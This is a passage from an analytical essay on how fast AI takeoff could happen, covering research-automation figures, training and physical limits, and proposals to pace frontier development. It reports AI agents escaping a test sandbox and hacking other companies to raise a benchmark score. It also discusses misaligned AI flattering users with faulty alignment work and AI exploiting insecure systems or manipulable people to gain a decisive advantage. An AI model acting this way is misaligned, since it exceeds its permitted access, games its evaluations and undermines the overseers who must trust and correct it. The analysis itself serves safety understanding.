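His central estimate of the efficiency returns is the 1.07 in the table of estimates. For the capability returns, he starts from METR's time horizons, which have doubled about every 131 days since 2023, and attributes 46% of their growth to better software. He then uses how long people took to do 96 of METR's tasks to estimate how much research work lies beyond a given horizon. By this estimate, each doubling of the horizon lets AI take over about 60% of the work that people still have to do. If people still had to do half of all the work, one doubling would cut their share to 20% and a second would cut it to 8%.

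This gives capability returns of 3.45, so each doubling of cumulative research would raise the ceiling about 11-fold, far more than an explosion requires.

Tadepalli ran 200,000 simulations with inputs drawn from the range of published evidence. An explosion occurred in 49% of them, and efficiency was usually the tighter limit. He warns that 49% is not the probability of an explosion, because the data are too noisy and too old for precise odds. The rate of efficiency progress is the biggest unknown. An explosion occurred in none of the fifth of simulations where efficiency progress was slowest, compared with 85% of the fifth where it was fastest.

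The model leaves out compute for experiments. It also makes two simplifications that could make an explosion look less likely than it is. AI never takes over every task in the model, and if AI became better than the best people at choosing research directions, that would count only as a gain in efficiency.

The capability estimate is less certain than its distance from 1 suggests. Only 15 of the 96 tasks took people more than four hours, and the longest took 18.5 hours, whereas some research problems take months. The model also assumes that AI can do every task up to a certain length and none beyond it, but success depends on the kind of task too. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports from internal records that the company's AI agents succeeded without help 79% of the time at monitoring training runs, but only 35% of the time at launching them and 25% at writing the code that runs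 finished models.

### What if some tasks always need people?

Economists argue that a few tasks that are hard to speed up can hold back a whole economy. Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones made this argument in *Artificial intelligence and economic growth* (2019), and Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti develop it in *Past automation and future A.I.* (2026), whose subtitle includes the phrase "weak links tame the growth explosion". If every task is essential, then as some become faster and cheaper, the slow ones take up a growing share of the time and money. As Tadepalli explains, this is why Aghion, Jones and Jones treat full automation as the condition for explosive growth.

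In Tadepalli's model, people always keep some tasks, but an explosion can still happen if their share of tasks shrinks fast enough. He therefore disagrees with the weak-link argument about whether that share keeps shrinking or stops because there is some work AI can't do.

Takeoff might not be slow even if some research tasks can never be automated. Suppose people always have to do 5% of the work. If tasks couldn't substitute for each other at all, research could become at most 20 times as fast. With an elasticity of substitution (σ) of 0.61, the limit would be about 2,200 times. At 20 times the speed, ten years of research would take six months if it got no harder. Without substitution, people would have to do a third of the work to limit the speed-up to threefold. Weak links are a good reason to doubt that growth will become infinite, but they would have to make up a large share of the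 work to spread a takeoff over many years.

In Davidson's 2023 compute-centred model, AI also takes over research gradually, but spending and the supply of chips grow at the same time. He guessed that AI able to do all cognitive tasks would need 10,000 times as much effective compute as AI able to do a fifth of them. He thought effective compute would probably grow more than fivefold a year during this period, and perhaps as much as 100-fold. Closing the gap would take 5.7 years at fivefold growth and 2 years at 100-fold growth.

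In Davidson's simulations, automation shortens the takeoff by a factor of about 2.5. He expected AI to make AI research 1.3 to 1.8 times as fast by the time it could do 20% of the economy's cognitive tasks. AI research might be easier to automate than the rest of the economy, so he also measured takeoff from AI that could do 20% of AI research to AI that could do all of it. He gave a 10% chance that this would take less than a year, a 30% chance that it would take less than three years and a 70% chance that it would take less than ten.

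### How much of the research does AI do?

That stretch may already have begun, by Anthropic's figures. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, the company estimated that Claude led 26% of its AI research and development in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. According to Tadepalli, Anthropic divided the work into 378 categories, weighted each by the staff time spent on it, and used its own models to rate how far AI had automated it. The company published only the totals.

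If AI did 26% of the work instantly and no task could substitute for another, research would be only 1.35 times as fast. With Tadepalli's σ, the limit would be about 2.2 times the current speed. Claude also helps with work that people lead, so the total effect could be larger.

Anthropic's figures also allow a rough check on Tadepalli's capability estimate. The share of work that Claude didn't lead fell by a quarter in six months, from about 99% to 74%. At the rate Tadepalli assumes, the share that only people can do would have fallen by 72% in that time. Putting the slower rate into his formula gives capability returns of about 0.8, which is too low for an explosion. The comparison isn't a fair test, because Claude may be able to do work that Anthropic doesn't yet let it lead, and the share could fall faster once AI can handle long projects. But it suggests that capability might be a tighter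 limit than benchmarks imply.

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam makes a similar complaint about forecasts based on METR's time horizons. He argues that OpenAI's and Google's internal data show AI handling much shorter tasks in real work, and that the gap is growing. Between June and October, the length of tasks OpenAI's agents could do at an 80% success rate grew much more slowly than the forecasts predicted. Slower growth wouldn't necessarily rule out an explosion, though. With Tadepalli's other central estimates, the capability returns stay above 1 as long as horizons double at least once every 15 months.

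OpenAI's agents have also improved on longer work. In March they completed an estimated 23% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. By October they completed 46% of those tasks, and 35% of tasks that would take four to eight hours, which is higher than their March rate on the shorter ones.

Code output has risen far more than anything else. Anthropic's staff merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as between 2021 and 2024. By the third quarter, each engineer was contributing over 45 times as much code as in 2024, according to a securities filing described in Infobae's *Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September* (2026). Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* warned that even the eightfold figure almost certainly overstated the productivity gain, because it measures the quantity of code and not its quality.

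Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, estimated how much more research eight times as much code would produce. If research always needed code and other work in the same proportions, eight times the code would mean eight times the research. If researchers can substitute extra code for other work, the gain is smaller. In a model where σ is 1 and coding makes up half of the work, the gain would be the square root of 8, or about 2.8 times. Kwa concludes that coding agents alone had made Anthropic's researchers more than twice as productive. He assumes that a line of AI-written code is as useful as a line was before, and some of his colleagues disagree with him.

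Survey estimates of how much AI raises productivity vary widely. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that, in informal polls, Anthropic staff said the company's best internal model made them about 12 times as productive, twice the figure they had given for Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier. METR treated these answers as very weak evidence. Anthropic had earlier reported a gain of about fourfold from another model, Mythos Preview. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* takes this to mean that the model was as useful as making every employee work four times as fast, including in meetings and while thinking, and considers that very unlikely.

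A better question is what researchers would give up to keep their coding agents for three months. When OpenAI asked them, the median answers were 30% of their team's compute and, in a separate question, 40% of its staff.

These answers give a rough estimate of how much the agents help. With Ho and Whitfill's two-thirds share for compute and a σ of 1, losing 30% of the compute would cut research output by 21%, and losing 40% of the staff would cut it by 16%. To be worth that much, the agents would have to raise output by about 27% or 19%, respectively. Researchers may not know what they would lose, and the damage would be greater if many teams gave up staff at once than if only one did. Still, gains of this size are much closer to Davidson's 1.3 than to the 12 in Anthropic's polls.

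### Has progress sped up?

METR has tried to measure the effect on progress itself. It spent about 11 weeks examining internal data and interviewing staff for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that, on Anthropic's own index of benchmark scores, its models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI, but was very unsure of that number.

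If AI supplied 80% of the extra speed, it made progress about 1.7 times as fast, so ten years of progress would take almost six. AI has therefore eased the shortage of research labour at Anthropic but is far from ending it. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish gives a reason in a statement reprinted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), where he says METR found that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to training models on its own.

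Coding may have stopped being the bottleneck, which would explain why 45 times as much code came with only twice as much progress. Another possible explanation is that much of the new code had little value. The published figures aren't enough to distinguish between the two.

METR acknowledged that its estimate could be too high. The index consists of tasks that are easy to check, and progress between 2023 and 2025 might have been unusually slow, which would make a return to normal look like an acceleration. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute wasn't the cause, but that alone doesn't rule out a contribution from more compute for experiments. Anthropic's redactions prevent outsiders from examining these alternatives.

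The acceleration might also be a single jump, like the one that reasoning models brought. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Zvi writes that Anthropic's public models alone could fit one step up at Mythos with an otherwise unchanged rate, but he thinks the newer internal models rule this out. He notes that Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. If METR is right, AI started to help sooner than some well-informed people expected.

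Google DeepMind reported in October that its own progress had not sped up significantly, even though AI wrote most of its production code, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). People still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. Google's internal index of AI ability had risen at a steady rate, and the company credited its Gemini 4 Argon model's above-trend score to more compute and investment.

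On 29 November, The News International reported that Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the lab's leaders, had called AI's help in building its successors a major factor in recent gains. Both accounts could be true if AI's contribution had grown very recently, or if AI had only made up for improvements getting harder to find. But the October report is better evidence than an interview because it gives measurements.

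### OpenAI's pretraining record

*Pretraining* is the first and largest stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. OpenAI measures the model's loss on internal code it hasn't seen, and a lower loss means better predictions. GPT-3.5 had a loss of 0.99. If OpenAI uses the standard units, this means the model typically gave the correct next word fragment a probability of 37%. At a loss of 0.76, the probability is 47%. OpenAI reports that its models began producing groundbreaking mathematics at about that level.

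METR's *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (2026) calculates from this record that loss has fallen about seven times as fast since early 2026 as it did from 2022 through 2025. Standard scaling laws would suggest a slowdown, so the acceleration looks like strong evidence that something has changed.

It is weaker evidence that AI caused the change. The earlier rate averages one large improvement, from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4, with almost three years in which the loss barely moved. Zvi points out that nearly all of OpenAI's progress in those years came from later stages of training, especially the shift to reasoning models. If OpenAI then went back to improving pretraining, loss could have fallen quickly even with people doing all the work. OpenAI credits automation with only a smaller part of the acceleration, but says AI has already contributed meaningfully to the design of its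 most recent models.

Some of the curve's shape might come from how OpenAI measured it. Between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, the company changed how it splits text into fragments. Longer fragments are harder to predict, so if OpenAI didn't correct for this, the curve could understate progress during the flat years. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects a measurement artefact, and OpenAI says the test set is small. Zvi doubts that this explains the pattern.

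### Discoveries outside the laboratories

If AI were removing a general shortage of research labour, publicly reported discoveries should be speeding up too. METR's *How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026) looked for this in August, before the proof of the Riemann hypothesis. It found a sharp acceleration in reports of security flaws, some in mathematics, and no clear acceleration in algorithms.

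The clearest numbers are for reported security flaws. OpenSSL, a program that encrypts internet traffic, had 6 reported flaws in 2025 and 39 by early August 2026. AI found at least 18 of the 39. For cURL, a tool for transferring data, the count rose from 9 in a year to 36 in less than six months, although many of the flaws that AI found were minor. Microsoft's reports came at about 2.5 times the previous year's rate, but only 1.3% of them mentioned AI.

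In 2026, AI helped solve three mathematics problems from well-known lists. The number of new papers in combinatorics, the mathematics of counting and arrangements, roughly doubled between January and July, but that shows only that people were writing more.

For algorithms, METR examined seven long-running records. Stockfish, the leading chess program, has gained about 50 Elo points a year from better software since 2013, with no sign of speeding up. An AI system cut the record for training a small image classifier by about 23%, which wasn't unusually large for that contest. The five contributions AI had made to the NanoGPT speedrun accounted for a fairly small share of the total improvement.

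This is some evidence against the idea that AI labour is already transforming algorithm research, because records like these suit AI well. A program can test each attempt and score it with a single number. The NanoGPT model is also small enough to train quickly, so a shortage of chips for huge experiments can't be holding the record back.

METR suggests that AI companies may be keeping their best algorithms secret. Anthropic has also limited how much its public model Claude Fable 5 helps with building leading language models, so outsiders may have weaker tools for some of this work. Money could matter too. Anthropic offered up to $100 million worth of AI use for finding and fixing security flaws, and the median OpenAI researcher's agents used $2,400 worth of AI a day in October at list prices. Few people are likely to spend that much on a public contest.

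Alternatively, the remaining improvements to these programs may be hard to find even for a large workforce. A security search can examine many programs, each with its own undiscovered flaws, whereas everyone working on Stockfish is trying to improve the same heavily optimised code. Extra labour will speed up AI research a great deal if it is more like the security search, but if it is more like improving Stockfish, progress could still be slow even with AI doing all the work.

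## Do waiting time and the physical world set a limit?

Some steps take time however many researchers and chips a company has. A model has to finish training before it can help build the next one, a drug trial has to run until doctors can see whether patients recover, and builders need a year or more to put up a factory. If superintelligence depends on steps like these, takeoff could be slow even if AI does all the research.

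### How long training takes

OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra on 100,000 chips for 90 to 120 days, according to Infobae's *OpenAI entrenó GPT-6 Astra con 100.000 GPUs* (2026). Three or four runs of that length fit into a year if each starts as soon as the last ends. A takeoff that needed ten such runs in a row would last at least 900 days, or about two and a half years.

Epoch AI found that training times for leading LLMs have grown about 1.4-fold a year since 2020. But chips and algorithms keep improving, so a company that starts a training run later can use better ones and may end up with the better model.

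Suppose a company wants the best possible model by a fixed date, and chips and algorithms together improve at a continuous rate *g* per year. If it starts training *T* years before that date, it gets *T* years of training, but with technology e^(−*gT*) times as good as what will be available at the end. The product of the two, *T* × e^(−*gT*), is highest when *T* = 1/*g*. Epoch AI estimates that algorithms improve 3-fold a year and chips 1.35-fold for the same money. That makes *g* about 1.4 and the best training run 8.6 months long, which matches Epoch AI's figure.

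The table keeps the same rate for chips and varies the rate for algorithms.

| Yearly gain from algorithms | Best length of run | Runs per year |
|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 8.6 months | 1.4 |
| 10-fold | 4.6 months | 2.6 |
| 4,096-fold (doubling every month) | 6 weeks | 8.6 |

Long training runs make less sense as progress gets faster, and also when a developer can't upgrade the chips partway through. For such a developer, Epoch AI's *The Longest Training Run* estimates that the best length is under three months.

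### Does every improvement need a new run?

Companies often release several models from one pretraining run. The blog post *Exploring Claude/GPT Knowledge Cutoffs* estimates when runs ended by asking models about dated events and looking for the date when they start to fail. It guesses that every Claude model from Opus 4.7 onwards came from a single run, with data ending around December 2025.

Later training can make the same base model much more capable. Jared Kaplan, now Anthropic's chief science officer, compared base models' prediction errors with their scores on Anthropic's version of Epoch's capabilities index. IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* reports that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had almost identical errors, 0.904 and 0.902, but scored 127 and 149. GPT-4.5 had a much better base, with an error of 0.876, but scored only 137. Reinforcement learning takes time too, but it lets developers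 make progress without waiting for a new base model.

Forethought's *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) estimates how much retraining would slow a software intelligence explosion. A developer who finds a way to train with half the compute can train the same model in half the time. In the central case, efficiency has to double about five times before AI research goes twice as fast. One more doubling, used to halve the training time, lets training speed up as much as research does, so the acceleration takes only about 20% longer.

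The delay is bigger if AI suddenly takes over the research while training runs are still long. Forethought also modelled this case, with algorithms improving about ten times as fast as in 2025. The table shows how long the model takes to reach infinite ability, though real progress would hit some other limit first.

| Doublings of efficiency needed to double the pace | No retraining | First run lasts 30 days | First run lasts 100 days |
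|---|---|---|---|
| 4.3 | 8 months | 16 months | 27 months |
| 3 | 5 months | 10 months | 16 months |
| 1.5 (with a faster start) | 1.3 months | 3.2 months | 4.6 months |

These numbers come from what Forethought calls a rough research note. Even the longest delay would only lengthen an eight-month explosion to just over two years. The explosion could take much longer if developers can't spread training over more chips, because they then couldn't use better algorithms to shorten training runs as easily.

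Each generation would also take longer if it needed a new data centre. Infobae reports that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, expects OpenAI's next model to need 400,000 chips, which could fill the company's entire Texas site. Anthropic has managed with less computing power. According to Kaplan, most of the Claude models it released in 2026 took under 10²⁶ operations to train, less than five times as many as GPT-4.

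If brain-like AI takes a couple of weeks to train, as Byrnes expects, 26 runs would fit into a year. If it takes ten times as long, two or three would still fit. If a single run is enough to reach superintelligence, which he doesn't rule out, the number of runs per year hardly matters.

But to fit twenty years of experience into two weeks, an AI would have to take it in about 520 times as fast as a person does. Computers can do that with text, recorded video and simulations, but not with events that can't be sped up.

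### How far can thinking replace experiments?

A superintelligence designing a drug might need to know something about human cells that nobody has measured. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), a Forethought paper on what would follow from automated research, represents this with a formula:

research effort = *C*^0.7 × *P*^0.3

*C* is cognitive labour, and *P* is physical labour and equipment. If *C* rises a hundredfold and *P* stays the same, research effort rises by a factor of 100^0.7, or about 25. The paper also assumes that researchers increasingly duplicate each other's work, so the pace of discovery is proportional to effort^0.75 and rises about 11-fold, before allowing for ideas getting harder to find.

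The weight of 0.7 comes from labour's share of American research spending. That share reflects laboratories where staff and equipment have increased together, so the weight may be badly wrong for a laboratory with a million times as many thinkers and no more equipment. Wages also pay for physical work, such as preparing samples, that a disembodied AI can't do.

The formula also assumes that σ, the elasticity of substitution, is exactly 1, so enough thinking can always make up for missing experiments. If σ were 0.8, a hundredfold rise in cognitive labour would increase effort about 13-fold. If σ were 0.5, effort would increase only 3.3-fold, and adding even more labour would barely increase it further.

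A footnote in the paper shows how much the choice of formula matters. In the model it describes, researchers first do the work that they can divide up, until little is left but waiting for experiments that have to happen in order. Progress then rises with the logarithm of research effort. For small changes in effort, this gives the same results as the 0.75 power. But if effort increases ten-million-fold, progress becomes about 178,000 times as fast under the power formula and only 13 times as fast under the logarithm. We can't tell from historical data which is closer, because research effort has never grown that much that quickly.

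The paper still considers a century of technological progress in a decade more likely than not. It argues that abundant AI labour would design better experiments, get more out of old data and replace some experiments with simulations. For example, Google DeepMind's AlphaFold has predicted the structures of more than 200 million proteins, and the paper estimates that laboratory methods would have needed 80 years to match what AlphaFold did in one year. But AlphaFold doesn't fully explain how proteins behave, and extra thinking helps most where people have already collected the data, as they had with the laboratory-measured structures that AlphaFold learned from.

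### Does superintelligence itself need this knowledge?

*Foom & Doom 1* uses "superintelligence" to mean the ability to find things out, not the knowledge an AI already has. By that standard, an AI that doesn't know a cure for Alzheimer's disease could be superintelligent if it would find one with far fewer experiments than people need.

The definition is less clear about speed. Suppose a drug takes ten years to develop, including six years of trials. An AI that did all the thinking instantly would still need six years for the trials, so it would develop drugs less than twice as fast as people, however much better it reasoned. It makes more sense to judge its intelligence by what it can work out from the evidence it has.

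AI research needs little knowledge of the physical world, because its experiments are mostly training runs. But LLMs learned to do AI research from millions of explanations and examples that people wrote. If AI invents a successor to the Transformer, nobody will have written about it, so AI may be worse at using its own inventions than at using human ones. Forethought expects AI to make up for this by writing its own practice material, and would be surprised if data problems of all kinds more than doubled the length of a software intelligence explosion.

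After that, AI would still have to learn thousands of jobs. A network trained on chess can't play Go, but the same learning method can master both, so Forethought expects learning methods that AI develops in a data centre to work elsewhere. If a thousand people in each occupation recorded their work for four months, AI would have over 300 years of recorded experience of each job.

This might not be enough for skills that people learn from slow feedback. An entrepreneur may wait five years to find out whether a strategy was right, so recordings made over four months would show very few strategies succeed or fail. But people start successful companies without having run hundreds before, so an AI that learns very well may not need much of this feedback either. Missing feedback would keep the AI below human level only if it were worse than people at learning from others' experience.

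### When output and intelligence disagree

Factories are a clearer limit on what AI can do in the world. The Forethought paper estimates that a power plant or high-tech factory takes one to three years to build, ignoring permits. In its scenario, automated factories can copy themselves in two years and three-quarters of them are making copies at any time, so their number doubles about every two and a half years. Robots might multiply faster, since the paper estimates that a $100,000 robot working nearly round the clock could pay for itself in under six months.

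Regulation also adds delays. In 2020, American regulators met to consider Pfizer's Covid vaccine almost a month after the company announced its trial results. The paper suggests that one reason was a rule requiring at least 15 days' public notice of such meetings.

Limits like these could make Christiano's test and Byrnes's definition give opposite results. Suppose a new paradigm goes from its first impressive results to superintelligence in six months, but factories and permits limit economic growth to 8%, 15%, 25% and 35% in the next four years. World output doubles over those four years, and doesn't double in a single year until year seven. This is a slow takeoff by Christiano's test, which doesn't take superintelligence into account, and a fast one by Byrnes's definition.

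The reverse could also happen. AI might improve gradually for ten years while regulators and cautious managers keep it out of most work, and economic growth stays at 3%. If they then all allowed it at once, output might double within a year without first having doubled over four years. Takeoff would be smooth by Byrnes's definition but fast by Christiano's test. This is harder to imagine, because somebody would have to build the factories and robots before growth could jump that far.

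### Should anyone measure takeoff by output?

Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the forecasters behind AI 2027, thinks world output is a poor guide to takeoff because growth is an effect of AI's abilities and may come years after them. He cares most about when people lose the ability to prevent a catastrophe, which could happen before growth speeds up. An AI that costs $1 million a day to run is far too expensive to replace ordinary workers, but it could be worth the money to a political faction. An AI seeking power might not need to win a conflict if it could persuade officials to ignore the people warning about it.

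As a historical parallel, he notes that European powers ruled most of the Americas and dominated the world's oceans by 1700, but world economic growth didn't really pick up until about 1850. He would rather judge a takeoff by whether people get warnings from smaller failures, how widely they recognise the danger, how many different AI systems and projects there are, and how strange the world has become.

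Measured output can also understate physical growth. When farming became more productive, food got cheaper and farming shrank as a share of the economy. If AI makes many goods almost free, measured output could grow much less than the quantity of goods.

The best reply to Kokotajlo is Christiano's argument that slightly weaker versions of a very powerful AI would come first. Companies would compete to use them, so economic growth should rise before the most dangerous systems arrive. Forethought guesses that AI will learn to do most work in competitive industries within a year of a software intelligence explosion, which would make the delay between ability and output fairly short.

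A one-year delay matters little if takeoff lasts ten years, but it could last longer than an entire fast takeoff. High growth would therefore be good evidence that a smooth takeoff was under way, but a fast takeoff could have started while growth was still ordinary.

### Which limits hold back intelligence itself?

Training time directly limits AI progress, but it seems likely to add months to a takeoff, or a year or two at most, unless developers can't shorten the runs. Physical experiments mainly limit what a superintelligence could achieve in fields such as medicine.

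Factories and adoption also mostly limit AI's effects, but they can slow the development of LLMs too. LLMs need chips, which factories have to make and developers pay for partly with revenue from customers. If customers adopted AI slowly, developers could afford less compute for the next generation. Byrnes doesn't expect this to affect brain-like AI, because its developers would have so little compute to pay for that they would feel little pressure to earn money from it. They might not release it before it became superintelligent.

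## What depends on whether a rate-limiter exists?

A rate-limiter that is slow to remove would give the world years with AI systems that are better than today's but well short of superintelligence. People could see those systems go wrong, correct them and use them for safety research. Rival developers would also have time to catch up with each other. If nothing slows brain-like AI down, most of these opportunities disappear.

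### Warning from weaker systems

On 21 July 2026, OpenAI revealed that its AI agents had escaped from a locked test environment and hacked into at least two other companies, Hugging Face and Modal Labs, while trying to get a higher score on a cybersecurity test. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said it was the first breach he had felt "viscerally" and that it forced the company to pause training. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* reports that Amodei later gave the incident as one of two reasons for slowing AI down.

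The agents were capable enough to alarm people, but nowhere near capable enough to take over the world. A smooth takeoff should produce many more warnings like this.

Byrnes expects brain-like AI to stay obscure until shortly before superintelligence. In *Foom & Doom 1*, he argues that once it starts to work, an engineer could spend her time preparing it for customers or making it much better, and that improving it would be more attractive because experiments would take few resources. He doubts that even its developers would use it much before it became superintelligent.

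If Greenblatt is right that an expensive early version would come first, its developer would have warning, but other people would find out only if the developer told them or released that version.

LLMs could still teach people to take AI risks seriously in general. But Byrnes thinks brain-like AI will be much more prone to scheming and deception than LLMs, so years of good experience with LLMs could make people too confident.

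### Time to test and correct

In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Amodei argued that developers should improve AI more slowly so that work on preventing risks can keep up. He called current models "an almost endless gold mine of insight" into how to build AI well and what can go wrong. He believed even an extra year or two would greatly reduce the danger if developers used it for *alignment*, the work of making AI pursue the goals people intend.

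That assumes that what researchers learn from one generation still applies to the next. This is more likely when the next generation is a slightly better version of the last one than when it belongs to a new paradigm.

Brain-like AI would also be harder to test, because it would keep learning. When tested, it might not know how to do something dangerous, but it might work it out a month later. Today's developers can at least test a model whose weights no longer change.

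If training takes two weeks, as Byrnes expects, a careful group could fit 13 rounds of training and testing into a six-month takeoff and run many experiments in parallel in each round. So a fast takeoff doesn't rule out testing, but the group would have to choose safety experiments over quicker progress. If a single training run went all the way to superintelligence, the group would have no earlier version to test.

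Byrnes concludes that researchers should work out how to align brain-like AI and test it in isolation while this kind of AI still looks irrelevant. They can start now because they can study brains.

### Help from AI with safety research

AI could do some of the alignment research itself. Byrnes has two objections, and only one of them depends on the speed of takeoff.

His general objection is that a misaligned AI wouldn't care about solving the problem properly. At best it would try to impress its users, and mistaken ideas about alignment often impress people. This would also be a problem in a smooth takeoff, although people would have longer to find the mistakes.

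The other objection, from Byrnes, is that by the time brain-like AI could make a real contribution to alignment research, it could very easily invent superintelligence. Inventing superintelligence would only require a little more trial and error, whereas alignment requires people or AI to anticipate problems that nobody has seen before.

The order matters for LLMs as well. Pachocki expects AI to help with alignment and monitoring, but Free Press Journal reports that he doubts this progress will keep up with the possible acceleration in pretraining. Suppose AI makes safety research twice as fast and the rest of AI research four times as fast. In one year, safety research would make two years of progress at the old pace, while the rest of AI research would make four.

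LLMs could also help prepare for brain-like AI before it exists, which Byrnes would welcome. But software can't check a plan for aligning a superintelligence the way it checked the proof of the Riemann hypothesis.

### Would rivals stay close in ability?

An AI has a *decisive strategic advantage* if it could defeat or take over all its competitors whenever it chose. Byrnes regards such an AI as a terrifying single point of failure, because everyone's future would depend on its goals.

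Christiano has suggested that well-behaved AI could reduce the danger by using up what he calls "free energy", meaning opportunities to gain power that nobody has taken yet. These include profitable investments, computers with poor security and people who are easy to manipulate. If well-behaved AI had already made the investments and secured the computers, a dangerous AI would have less to exploit.

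Byrnes replies that what counts as an opportunity depends on ability. Five years of mediocre AI would use up only the opportunities that mediocre AI can find, and a superintelligence would then find many others. He thinks splitting the takeoff into three or five stages wouldn't help, because at least one stage would still be a big enough jump to overwhelm everything before it.

His argument gets weaker as the stages get smaller. If thirty systems came out at intervals of a few months, each new one would face many slightly older systems that together had far more chips. To defeat them all, it would need a much larger advantage in ability. Byrnes considers progress that gradual implausible, so this disagreement also depends on whether there is a rate-limiter.

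Kokotajlo argued in 2019 that even a smooth takeoff might leave one project decisively ahead. He imagined a takeoff like the Industrial Revolution but 10 to 100 times as fast. He thought a thirty-year technological lead had probably been enough for world domination since industrialisation. In the faster takeoff, a lead of between four months and three years should be enough. Leads that long are fairly common, so a company might only have to keep its lead for a few years.

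In *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*, Kokotajlo withdrew a key step in this argument. He had overlooked that leads measured in time shrink when everyone speeds up. For example, if a company has 300 secret ideas and its rivals find 100 a year, it is three years ahead. If the rivals start finding 1,000 a year, its lead falls to less than four months. At that speed it would need a three-year lead to dominate, so it would be no closer to domination than before.

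How much a lead shrinks depends on where the leader's progress comes from. Kokotajlo compares two projects that share nothing to identical cars accelerating onto a motorway three seconds apart. The distance between them grows, but they stay three seconds apart. If the leader gets 90% of its new ideas from published work, the effect is like a strong wind pushing both cars, and the gap in seconds shrinks dramatically.

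Kokotajlo still thinks a project could get decisively ahead if it did about 30% of the important research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years. A company whose AI researchers worked in secret might reach that share. One reader added that spying and leaks might not speed up as much as research, which would help the leader keep its ideas secret. Kokotajlo agreed this would matter but was unsure whether it would be enough to stop leads from shrinking.

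### Which limiter is it?

Governments have more control over compute than over other possible rate-limiters, because a few companies make the best chips and large data centres are hard to hide. If superintelligence needs far more chips than anyone has, limiting the supply would directly slow its development.

But governments would have to set the limit in the right place. A rule that covered only single training runs above 10²⁶ operations would have missed most of the Claude models released in 2026. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) reports that the missed models included some that advanced the frontier.

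Byrnes's estimate for brain-like AI is 5,000 times lower still. If he is right, tens of thousands of groups around the world could train a superintelligence once they knew how, and governments would find it almost impossible to track the ten or so chips each needed.

If the missing ingredient is an idea, governments have little to control before someone finds it. Byrnes thinks the most important research consists of small-model experiments published freely online. He points out that when the United States restricted exports of an algorithm, it spread anyway and courts struck down the restrictions. He also worries that campaigns against LLMs help researchers who are trying to replace LLMs, because they can present their own work as safer. An idea that works only in very large models would be easier to control, because anyone using it would still need a large data centre.

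A shortage of human researchers limits the pace of AI progress without government action, but only until automation removes the shortage. To keep people as the rate-limiter, governments or companies would have to restrict how AI systems help build their successors.

### "Pacing the Frontier"

On 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI disclosed the break-ins, employees of leading AI companies published an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier". More than 1,200 had signed it by the next day (Nolan 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). They asked the US government to help build the tools to slow AI development if that ever became necessary, but they weren't asking anyone to slow down yet.

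OpenAI endorsed the idea in a statement that Zvi quotes in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. Companies want such tools because a company that slows down alone may fall behind. Axios compares their position to the prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by continuing, regardless of what the other does, though both would prefer that everyone stopped.

The letter itself doesn't slow AI development, but the tools could eventually slow any part of it that governments could check. That might work for a few large companies training LLMs, but not for a small group that inspectors didn't know about.

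### A wait between models

Amodei (2026) made a more specific proposal on 30 November. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* outlines a law that would include a speed limit on *recursive self-improvement*, in which AI builds its own successors without people. After training a much stronger model, a company would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using it to develop the next one. According to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*, a qualified agency could extend the wait, and companies could still use the model for safety work.

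A rule requiring a 90-day wait before a new model can be used for research would slow the feedback loop between better AI and faster research, but by less than 90 days, because the older model could keep working. If the new model does research twice as fast as the old one, the old one can do 45 days' worth of the new one's work during the wait, so the delay is 45 days. If the new model is ten times as fast, the delay is 81 days. The rule therefore causes a longer delay when the improvement between models is larger.

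Anthropic has begun with a voluntary wait of 14 days, which the mathematician Olle Häggström finds hopelessly inadequate. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), he supposes that six more generations of Claude follow once recursive self-improvement takes off. The table shows the total delay over those generations.

| Wait after each model | Each new model works twice as fast | Each new model works ten times as fast |
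|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 6 weeks | 11 weeks |
| 60 days | 6 months | 11 months |
| 90 days | 9 months | 16 months |

Only the longest wait, combined with very large improvements between models, would provide the extra year or two that Amodei hoped for in September. Anthropic has also postponed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. UA.News' *OpenAI 和 Anthropic 提议放缓人工智能的发展* notes that smaller research projects are continuing, which will make up for part of the delay.

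Amodei would also let a regulator block models that pass certain levels of ability unless safety has improved to match. He prefers this to limits on compute. Zvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, supports testing and risk reports but doubts they would have much effect, because an uncooperative company could meet the requirements with a report that wasn't honest about the risks.

The wait would do little about brain-like AI. In Byrnes's scenario, people can develop it without help from earlier models, and if one training run is enough, there is no next model to delay. Rules based on what a system can do could in principle cover any paradigm, but Amodei wants the law to apply only to companies at or near the frontier. The law might therefore not cover a small project until it had trained the dangerous system.

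### Limits based on predicting text

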